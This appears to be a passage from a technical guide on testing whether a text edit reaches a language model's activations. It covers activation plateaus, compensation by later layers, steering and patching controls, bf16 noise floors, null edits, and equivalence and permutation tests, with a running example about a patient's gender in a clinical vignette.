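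They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from books. The jumps were sharper in larger models and sharpened during training, while models with random parameters showed nearly straight lines. Similar patterns appeared in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

In an earlier report, *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), Stefan found a related pattern. Rotating activations from real text towards random directions barely changed GPT-2's output until the angle reached about 40°, but rotating an artificial vector with realistic statistics changed the output immediately. The report also found that moving towards another prompt's activation affected the output sooner than moving in a random direction. In a later note, Stefan was less confident in this second result because differences in the baseline might explain much of it.

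The 2026 paper *Evidence for feature-specific error correction* describes such differences between directions. However, Ahmad and colleagues measured straight-line responses, so not every response has a plateau.

Plateaus would make a weak edit even less informative. Suppose a diagnosis changes only after the gender representation has moved halfway from male to female. An edit that moves it 30% of the way then leaves the output unchanged, and a researcher who assumes that the output changes in proportion to the representation will wrongly conclude that the full change would have no effect either. To check for a plateau, the researcher can patch in mixtures of the original and full-swap states at "is", with α at 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and plot the output.

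The 2024 results do not show that such a threshold exists for gender. The example prompts differed in the last word, and the researchers changed the activation at that word. Two versions of the vignette end in the same word, so they are probably closer to the similar pairs, for which the output changed more smoothly.

### Compensation by later layers

If an intervention changes an activation but the output stays the same, later layers may have cancelled the change. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, March 2026), a clinical study, gives this explanation for a complete null result. The researchers gave Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct 400 patient messages, 144 of which described a hazard that required action. A linear probe separated hazardous from harmless messages almost perfectly (AUC 0.982), but the model's answers flagged only 65 of the 144.

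To correct the missed cases, Basu and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations in layer 14. A sparse autoencoder is a network that describes an activation as a combination of many features, only some of which are active at a time. They found 3,695 features associated with hazards and fixed the 20 most strongly associated ones at their average values in correctly flagged cases, or at twice those values. This corrected none of the 79 missed hazards and disrupted none of the 65 correct answers. Fixing the values of random features had no effect either.

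They attribute the result to the residual stream, where later layers can absorb or overwrite a change made in an earlier one, but they did not test this explanation. They do not report how far the intervention moved the activations in layer 14 or what happened to the difference in later layers.

Several other explanations fit the same result. On average, about 1,455 features were active at each token, so changing 20 of them may have barely changed the state. The chosen features may correlate with hazards without affecting the answer. An error in the code that left the intervention inactive would also produce zeros in every condition, including the random one. Basu and colleagues classified the answers by searching for phrases such as "call 911", so smaller changes in wording would not have counted.

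Their other experiments show that changing a single layer can affect this model's answers. In layer 23, they added a vector pointing from the average state for missed hazards to the average state for detected ones. At a strength of 5, this corrected 10 more cases than it disrupted, while a random direction disrupted 6 more than it corrected. At a strength of 10, the targeted vector corrected 19 missed hazards and disrupted 4 correct answers. However, these results do not settle what happened in the null experiment, because only a few of the model's 28 layers come after layer 23, which leaves less opportunity for compensation than after layer 14.

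A direct test would first measure how much the activations in the altered and unaltered runs differ immediately after the intervention. If the difference is close to zero, the manipulation failed. If it is large but shrinks in later layers, those layers may be compensating for the change. If it remains large up to the final layer, the model may not use it for this answer.

A second experiment can distinguish compensation by later blocks from a state that has no direct effect on the output. The researcher repeats the intervention but forces all later attention and MLP blocks to add exactly what they added in the unaltered run, so the original change reaches the final layer intact. If the output changes now but did not when the later blocks ran normally, those blocks must have cancelled the effect. Without this test, compensation is only one possible reason for a null result, and Ahmad and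 colleagues measured only partial compensation.

### Information that a probe finds but a patch does not control

*The belief-action gap in language model agents*, described at the start, reports a similar gap between reading a state and changing it. The model gpt-oss-20b moves through a text-based grid, where it has to collect a key and open a door. The experiments targeted the activations at roughly the last 12 tokens of its reasoning, just before it chose a direction.

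Steering these activations towards an action worked no better than adding a random vector. Replacing a low-dimensional part of the state with the corresponding part from another decision never produced the intended action. At the best layer tested, replacing the whole state at these tokens changed the action in 25.0% of cases and led to the other decision's action in 20.8%. This means 83% of the changed actions matched the other decision, whereas only about a third would have matched if they had been spread evenly over the three alternatives. Replacing the whole state therefore transferred some information about the action.

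The steering result is weaker evidence of a gap than it appears, because the probe and the intervention concerned different properties. The probe predicted how strongly the model favoured any one action, while the intervention was meant to change which action it favoured. The first property can be easy to read from a state even if editing that state is the wrong way to control the second.

Changes to the reasoning text had much larger effects. One test added a sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct. In the cases used for the main analysis, this sentence always changed the preferred action when the action the model would eventually choose had a probability below 0.7. When that probability was 0.95 or more, the sentence changed the preference 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preference in only 9.6% of all cases.

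This contrast could arise even if the activations at the chosen site matter. A new sentence adds tokens that every later position can attend to in every layer, whereas the activation patches changed only a short window in one layer and left the rest of the context supporting the original action. So a weak effect from such a patch does not imply that a text edit would also have a weak effect.

### Steering as a positive control

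If a text edit has no effect, a researcher may want a positive control to show that the experiment could have detected one. Activation steering could serve as this control. It adds a fixed vector v to the activations, usually the difference between the average activations of two groups of prompts. Steering along the gender direction g changes the measured gender representation by a known amount, and the researcher can then check whether the output changes.

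But the resulting states differ from those that any text produces. In April 2026, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that a steered activation almost surely matches no prompt's activation exactly. The proof extends the injectivity argument of Nikolaou and colleagues. For a steered prompt s and any candidate prompt s′, define

c(θ) = ‖r(s′; θ) − r_steered(s; θ)‖²,

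where θ is again the list of model parameters and r the activation at the chosen position and layer. The steering vector is an average of some activations minus an average of others, so it is also a real-analytic function of θ. The function c is therefore real-analytic too, and Mishra and colleagues show that it is not zero everywhere. The rest of the argument is the same as for two ordinary prompts.

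The theorem requires at least two prompts in each group. With one prompt in each, v would be the difference between two individual activations, and adding it to one would give exactly the other, which is the same as patching. The paper also proves that if a vector is chosen to reproduce another prompt's activation at one position, the activations at the next position will almost surely differ.

Mishra and colleagues used the SIPIT algorithm to try to recover prompts from activations in three models with up to about 1 billion parameters. SIPIT recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations but found no match for steered ones, even at the first token. The closest natural activations usually came from the original prompt, including under strong steering. Steering had moved the activations away from those of the original prompt without bringing them close to those of another prompt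 of the same length.

The theorem rules out only exact matches. A steered state could still be extremely close to a natural one, and Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness to future work. Their result therefore does not prove that steered states are unrealistic in a way that affects the output.

Patched runs are also not entirely natural, because the inserted vector comes from one real prompt and the activations around it come from another. By the injectivity theorem, the vector at "is" almost surely identifies the edited vignette, while the unpatched positions after "man" identify the original, so no prompt produces this combination.

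Steering has a more practical weakness as a positive control for a text edit. It adds the gender signal directly at "is", so it doesn't test whether attention carries the signal there from the edited word, which is the step in doubt. Measuring the movement along g immediately afterwards is also circular, because the researcher has just added g. If steering changes the diagnosis, the output can respond to movement along g, but changing a word may still not produce that movement.

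A failed steering experiment is ambiguous too. The vector may leave out other changes that normally accompany a change of gender, or it may be added at too late a layer. A strong vector may also push the activations far outside their usual range, where the model can behave differently.

Changing every gender cue in the text is a better positive control for the one-word edit than steering is. Like the one-word edit, it changes the activations through the input text, so it produces a state that a real prompt can reach. The researcher can first confirm that this swap moves the activation at "is" along the target direction, then patch the resulting state into the original run to test its effect on the diagnosis. Steering is still useful for measuring how the output responds to different amounts of movement, within the range that real vignettes produce.

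## Test design: null controls for an edit's effect on activations

Changing every gender cue in the vignette shows that a measurement at "is" can detect a change in the patient's gender. Null controls show what else could produce the same reading. Rounding errors, a change of wording, a change to another fact about the patient, or the mere presence of the word "woman" can all change the activations, and each needs a different control.

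### Repeated runs and the noise floor

Rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. In bf16, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. A GPU usually runs several prompts together as a batch, and the batch size affects how it splits up long sums. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different activations in a batch of 4 and in a batch of 16. According to the Thinking Machines blog post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, quoted in Willison (2025), online models give varying answers even when they always choose the most likely token, mainly because the batch size changes with the load on the server.

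Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how much this changes activations, using batches of 4, 8 and 16 prompts and three number formats. The table gives the median relative distance between the vectors for the same prompt at two batch sizes, at the last prompt token:

| Model | bf16 | fp16 | fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.013 | 0.0017 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.010 | 0.0013 | 0 |
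| Gemma-3-4B | 0.0049 | unusable | 0.0000005 |

fp16 keeps three more binary digits than bf16, which makes its steps eight times finer, and the noise was nearly eight times smaller. Gemma's activations, however, exceeded the largest number that fp16 can hold. The zeros for fp32 come from one type of GPU and a few batch sizes, so other setups may not reproduce them.

Repeating a run exactly is a poor way to measure this noise. *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) reports that, for Qwen3-4B, repeating the same batch left every answer score unchanged, but switching from single prompts to batches of eight changed the scores by a median of 0.25 and by as much as 1.75. A noise floor based on exact repeats would be zero, and almost any edit would exceed it. Rerunning each original vignette in batches of different sizes is a better way to measure the noise.

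Even when repeated runs give identical results, rounding affects the original and edited prompts differently, because they involve different numbers. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026), which studies a model that revises its internal state over several passes, treats this as a null hypothesis and compares the change in each coordinate with the bf16 rounding error for a number of that size. One rounding error is a low threshold, though, since Khatri found that changing the batch size alone typically moved coordinates by two to four steps of the format. A simpler check is to recompute some of the prompt pairs in fp32 and see whether the edit has the same effect.

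The noise floor must use the same layer and distance measure as the edit's effect. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports that the absolute distance between bf16 and fp16 activations in TinyLlama-1.1B grew from 0.002 at the first layer to 0.92 at the last. In Khatri's models, the relative distance between activations computed at different batch sizes hardly grew with depth. These findings are compatible because activation vectors usually get longer in later layers, which can increase absolute distance without increasing relative distance.

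Noise along the target direction needs to be measured separately. In the invented example, the vector at "is" has length 100, and the class means for male and female patients are 20 apart. Noise of 1% moves the vector by 1 unit. If that noise is spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, typically about 0.016 units lie along the target direction, which is less than 0.1% of the gap. If all of it lies along the target direction, it covers 5% of the gap, more than the 4% that the one-word edit covered. Khatri found that noise tends to be larger in directions where the activations vary more, so it isn't safe to assume an even spread.

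The noise has no consistent direction. Activations at batch sizes 4, 8 and 16 were all about the same distance from each other in each of the 224 bf16 and fp16 comparisons. If larger batches pushed the activations steadily one way, the distance from 4 to 16 would equal the sum of the other two distances. The noise should therefore largely average out over many vignettes.

This holds only while the model reads a fixed text. If the read-out position is in text the model generates, rounding can change the text itself. In Khatri's bf16 runs, a new batch size changed the first generated token for 2.1% of prompts, and by the 20th token, 25% of pairs of runs were on different tokens. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a reasoning model on competition mathematics with 12 combinations of batch size, GPU type and number of GPUs. The standard deviation of the model's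 accuracy across these setups was 9 percentage points in bf16 and zero in fp32. A researcher can avoid this problem by appending the same fixed response to both prompts, as Im and colleagues did.

### Edits that leave gender alone

Replacing "man" with a near-synonym such as "gentleman" can serve as a null edit that controls for general sensitivity to wording. If it moves the activations as far along the target direction as replacing "man" with "woman" does, the movement is not evidence that gender information reached the activations.

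Yang and colleagues say that the right null edit, like the right control condition in an experiment, depends on the question. Their baseline of a fixed opening sentence would suit a one-word substitution poorly, because adding a sentence shifts every later token. They also suggest that future work define a distribution of acceptable small edits and test the target edit against it. In the vignette, this would mean using several near-synonyms and several harmless substitutions elsewhere in the text, since any single one may have an unusually large or small effect.

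A matched edit to an unrelated property tests whether the measurement is specific to gender. For example, the researcher can change "58-year-old" to "52-year-old". This changes a real fact about the patient, close to the word under test, so it may disturb the activations as much as the edit to "woman" does, but it should move them little along the gender direction. If it moves them a lot, that direction may respond to any new fact about the patient, or the vignettes used to estimate it may have mixed age with gender.

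Texts that lack the property can also serve as controls. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) tested truth probes on statements about invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A probe with only two categories has to classify such a statement as true or false, and common probes often did so with high confidence. Similarly, a gender direction gives a score for any text, including a vignette that says only "the patient" and uses no pronouns. If such vignettes score as strongly male, a high male score elsewhere is weak evidence that the model has represented a male patient.

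### The same word in another place

The target edit may change the activations at "is" only because the word "woman" appears somewhere in the prompt. To test this, the researcher can begin every version of the prompt with a sentence about a caller, such as "A man calls an ambulance for a neighbour." The target edit then replaces "man" with "woman" in the description of the patient, and the null edit makes the same replacement in the sentence about the caller, which leaves the patient's gender unchanged.

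If changing the caller's gender moves the activations along the target direction as much as changing the patient's does, the measurement cannot distinguish the patient's gender from the presence of a gendered word. The model may also have confused the two people, in which case the movement reflects a real error about the patient. Asking the model "Is this patient male?" after each version can help identify such errors.

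As another check, the activations at positions before the edit should match. If they differ by more than the noise floor, the script is comparing the wrong tokens or has loaded the wrong file.

These checks use differences between two prompts. A probe's score for a single prompt can be misleading at positions where the property has not yet come up. "The city of Riga is in Latvia" can't be judged true or false before the word "Latvia", but Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad show that truth probes give confident scores on earlier words such as "the" and "of". Subtracting the original prompt's score from the edited prompt's score removes any such bias that both share.

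### Why significance alone misleads

In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) tested whether one passage of text has a lasting effect on a model's training. They trained 32 small GPT-2 models, eight under each of four conditions, and used the same eight random seeds in each condition. Models with the same seed were identical up to step 200 of 9,536. At that step, in three of the conditions, they replaced one of the 256 texts in the training batch. The new text contained a 194-token passage about a real person, a similar passage about an invented person, or random characters. In the fourth condition, they left the batch unchanged.

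As a manipulation check, Speck and Shepard compared the training loss at step 200, before the new text had changed any weights:

| Comparison | Mean difference in loss | t |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters against the usual text | 0.00108 | 3.22 |
| Invented person against the usual text | 0.000236 | 0.71 |
| Real person against the usual text | 0.000061 | 0.19 |
| Invented person against real person | 0.000175 | 13.92 |

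The last comparison has a p-value of about two in a million because its standard error is tiny. The difference in the second row is larger, but its t-statistic, which is the average difference divided by its standard error, is only 0.71. In the last comparison, the same model read both passages for each seed, surrounded by the same text, so the difference hardly varied between seeds. The usual text was different for every seed, and the differences in the second row varied about 26 times as much.

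The value of 13.92 shows only that the two passages are different texts, because there is no noise between runs. Speck and Shepard note that two passages differing only in punctuation would give the same kind of result. Testing eight models also doesn't show whether other passages about real and invented people would differ in the same way, because all eight received the same pair.

A test of whether an edit moved the activations has the same weakness. The distance between activations cannot be negative, and the injectivity theorem implies that it is almost never exactly zero. If the software gives identical results on every repeat, a test against zero will be significant for "woman", "gentleman" and an added comma.

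The study also shows why the unedited prompt can be the wrong baseline. Speck and Shepard tested whether the models had learned the passages by comparing how well each group predicted the passage it had read with how well the other group, which had read the other passage, predicted it. Fifty steps after exposure, the advantage was 0.039 nats (a unit of prediction error) for the passage about the invented person and 0.044 for the one about the real person. Both advantages appeared in all eight seeds.

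At the end of training, they found no such advantage. But when they used the models trained on the usual text as the baseline, one group appeared to show a significant effect on a passage it had never read (0.052 nats, p = 0.013 after correction). They attribute this to changes shared by all models that had received an unusual text. Similarly, a researcher who compares "woman" only with the original "man" in the vignette could mistake the general effect of an edit for an effect of gender.

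### A donor prompt with the same answer

Activation patching also needs null controls, because an inserted vector carries more than the feature of interest. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tests whether patching can move a computation, such as choosing the largest number, from the prompt that supplies the activation (the donor) to another prompt.

In an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Quirke inserted a part of the donor's state that carried information about comparisons such as "largest" and "smallest". This raised the log-probability of the donor's answer by 0.222, and stronger interventions had larger effects. These results do not by themselves show that the patch transferred the instruction to make a particular comparison.

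The same-answer control replaces the donor with a prompt that has the same answer but requires a different computation. For instance, an addition and a multiplication can both have the answer "9". These controls could change the scores about as much as the original patch did, so the original increase did not show that the patch had transferred a computation. The patch also did not change the preferred answer in prompts where two answers were nearly tied.

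In another case, a same-computation control exposed a similar error. Patching an activation from a prompt about adding times into one about subtracting them raised the log-probability of the donor prompt's answer by 1.209. When the donor prompt required the same computation as the receiving prompt, the patch had no new computation to transfer, yet the increase was 1.338. Even impossible answers became more likely, which suggests that the patch carried general information about the donor prompt.

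Suppose that patching the state from the full gender swap into the vignette lowers the log-odds of a heart attack from 2.0 to 1.6. A same-answer donor would be a vignette about a man whose symptoms make a heart attack only as likely as it is in the female version. If patching in its state also lowers the log-odds to 1.6, the original patch may have moved a partly computed diagnosis rather than the patient's gender. Changing "two hours" to "two weeks" gives a similar null edit for the activation measurements, since it may alter the diagnosis but not the gender. It tests whether the state moves along the gender direction even when the gender stays the same.

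Patching and steering also need a control for the size of the change. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) pushed the activations of Qwen 3.5-2B along a direction that separates English from Chinese. After a push at layer 18, 99.4% of the characters the model wrote were Chinese, compared with 2.7% after a push of equal size in a random direction. In the late layers of a smaller Llama model, random pushes also caused some language switching, so part of the effect there came from the disturbance itself.

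A positive control can mislead if its task is easier than the one under test. Quirke added a known task vector to a prompt that left the task open, and the success rate rose from 26.7% to 80%. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, the same vector never worked. Adding "woman" to a vignette without any gender cues would be a poor positive control for the one-word edit, because four male pronouns conflict with that edit.

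### Comparing the target edit with its null edits

Each vignette should supply its own comparison. For vignette i, let s_i be the target edit's movement along the target direction as a share of the gap between the class means, and let n_i be the average movement for one kind of null edit. The quantity to analyse is

d_i = s_i − n_i.

The researcher should compare the target edit with each kind of null separately. Suppose "woman" moves the activations more than a change of age does, but no more than a change of caller does. Averaging the nulls together would hide the second result.

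A paired t-test asks whether the average of d_i differs from zero. A permutation test does the same without assuming a normal distribution. If the target edit were just another harmless edit, it would not matter which edit in each vignette had the label "target". The researcher therefore chooses one edit at random in every vignette, treats it as the target, and recalculates the average difference. After 9,999 such shuffles, the one-sided p-value is

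p = (1 + number of shuffles with an average at least as large) / 10,000.

The independent units are vignettes, not tokens. If a study measures 50 tokens in each of 40 vignettes, it has 2,000 measurements, but those within a vignette all depend on the same edit. When m measurements have a correlation of ρ with one another, they contain about as much information as

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.5, that is about 2 per vignette, or 78 in total instead of 2,000. Treating all 2,000 as independent would make the standard error about five times too small. Averaging over the tokens first, so that each vignette contributes one number, avoids this.

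Reruns with new batch sizes also do not count as new vignettes, and 20 vignettes that differ only in the patient's age are closer to one case than to 20. Speck and Shepard formed 28 pairs from eight models to estimate how much training runs differ, but counted only eight independent units because each model appeared in seven pairs. They also advise putting further effort into new texts rather than new seeds. Bootstrap intervals should likewise resample whole prompts, keeping each prompt's target and null edits together, as Yang and colleagues do in their tests.

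Searching over layers and positions adds false positives. With 32 layers and 50 positions there are 1,600 tests, and at a 5% threshold about 80 will be significant even if the edit has no effect beyond that of the null edits. The simplest solution is to choose one layer and position with separate vignettes, then test only that combination. If the search is part of the study, the Holm correction limits the chance of even one false positive. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Quirke used for some of his tests, is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

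Neighbouring layers usually give similar results, which makes the Holm correction stricter than necessary. A permutation test can account for this similarity. In each shuffle, the researcher uses the same random labels at every layer and position and records only the largest standardised effect across all of them. An observed effect is significant if it exceeds 95% of these maxima.

### Showing that an edit did not arrive

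A small or noisy study can miss a large effect, so a non-significant result does not show that an edit failed to change the model's activations. The minimum detectable effect is one measure of a study's sensitivity. It is the smallest effect the study would detect in, say, 80% of attempts.

The end-of-training results from Speck and Shepard show why the minimum detectable effect matters. For the passage about the invented person, the minimum was 0.025 nats, well below the 0.039 nats they had measured soon after exposure, so an effect that had stayed the same size would probably have shown up. For the passage about the real person, the minimum was 0.079 nats, above the earlier effect of 0.044 nats, so the failure to detect the effect at the end is weak evidence that it had faded.

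An equivalence test directly tests whether an effect is small. The researcher sets a margin M, the largest movement that would count as negligible, and tests the hypothesis that the true movement is M or more and the hypothesis that it is −M or less. Rejecting both at the 5% level shows that the movement lies between −M and M. This is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within that range. Requiring the 95% interval to lie within it is a stricter standard.

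The researcher must fix the margin before seeing the results. Otherwise, a researcher who sees an interval that reaches 24% can choose a margin of 25%, and almost any study can claim that the edit did not reach the activations. In one of his steering experiments, Quirke set a reference rate of 30% in advance. The model gave the answer to the inserted operation in none of 32 attempts, which puts the upper limit of the 95% interval at 10.9% and rules out an effect as large as the reference rate for this intervention. He also required the intervention to have a measurable effect on the output, because an intervention that did nothing would also produce zeros.

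In the running example, whose numbers are again invented, the researcher sets the margin at 20% of the positive control's shift. Across 64 vignettes, changing every gender cue moves the activations at "is" by 92% of the gap between the class means, so the margin is 0.20 × 92 = 18.4% of the gap. The one-word edit moves them by 4% of the gap after subtracting the effect of its null edits. The standard deviation between vignettes is 12 percentage points, so the standard error is 12/√64 = 1.5 points and the 95% interval is 1% to 7%.

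The interval excludes zero, so the edit has a detectable effect on the target direction. It also lies entirely inside the margin, so the effect is negligible by the researcher's standard. With only four vignettes and the same average and standard deviation, the interval would run from about −15% to 23%. The result would not be significant, but it would not show equivalence either, because movements above 18.4% would remain plausible.

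The positive control's shift is also an estimate. To allow for this, the researcher can subtract 20% of the full swap's movement from the one-word edit's movement in each vignette and test whether the average result is below zero. For movement in the other direction, the researcher can add the 20% instead and test whether the average is above zero.

The margin should depend on the size of the output effect that matters. Suppose the full swap lowers the log-odds of a heart attack by 0.8. If the output changes in proportion to the representation, a movement at the 20% margin would lower the log-odds by 0.16. A researcher who cares about changes of 0.1 needs a margin of 12.5% or less. The interval of 1% to 7% also falls within that margin, but switching to the smaller margin after seeing the interval would defeat its purpose.

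A claim that the edit did not change the activations anywhere requires the interval to lie inside the margin at every layer and position tested. This claim needs no correction for multiple testing, because each additional test makes the claim harder to establish. Reporting only the layer with the smallest change would not be a fair test.

### What each pattern of results permits

In the table below, the noise floor column shows whether the edit moved the vector at "is" more than reruns of the original did. The null edit column shows whether the target edit moved the activations further along the target direction than the null edits did. "Inside" and "outside" mean that the target edit's whole interval lies inside or outside the margin. A positive control works if it clearly moves the activations along the target direction. The output also needs a margin, because "unchanged" means that any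 effect beyond that of the null edits is negligibly small, not merely non-significant.

| Noise floor | More than null edits? | Target direction | Positive control | Output | Conclusion permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not exceeded | No | Inside | Works | Either | No detectable change at this position. Check the token IDs, the position and the cache |
| Exceeded | Either | Any | Fails | Either | None about arrival. The direction, layer or position may be wrong |
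| Exceeded | No | Inside | Works | Unchanged | The edit did not arrive, to within the margin. The output does not test the feature |
| Exceeded | Yes | Inside | Works | Unchanged | The edit arrived only weakly. The output is a poor test of the feature |
| Exceeded | Either | Inside | Works | Changed | The output probably changed by another route, such as a clash of wording or a different layer |
| Exceeded | No | Outside | Works | Either | The measurement is not specific, because null edits move it as much |
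| Exceeded | Yes | Outside | Works | Unchanged | The edit arrived. The model may not use the feature here, or later layers may compensate |
| Exceeded | Yes | Outside | Works | Changed | The edit arrived, and the feature may explain the output. Patching can test this |
| Exceeded | Either | Crosses the margin | Works | Either | Undecided. The study needs more vignettes |

If the diagnosis stays the same in the running example, the fourth row applies. The researcher can say that changing "man" to "woman" moved the gender representation at "is" by less than a fifth of the full swap's effect, measured in the chosen layer and along the chosen direction. To learn whether gender affects the diagnosis, the researcher has to compare the outputs for the original and fully swapped inputs.
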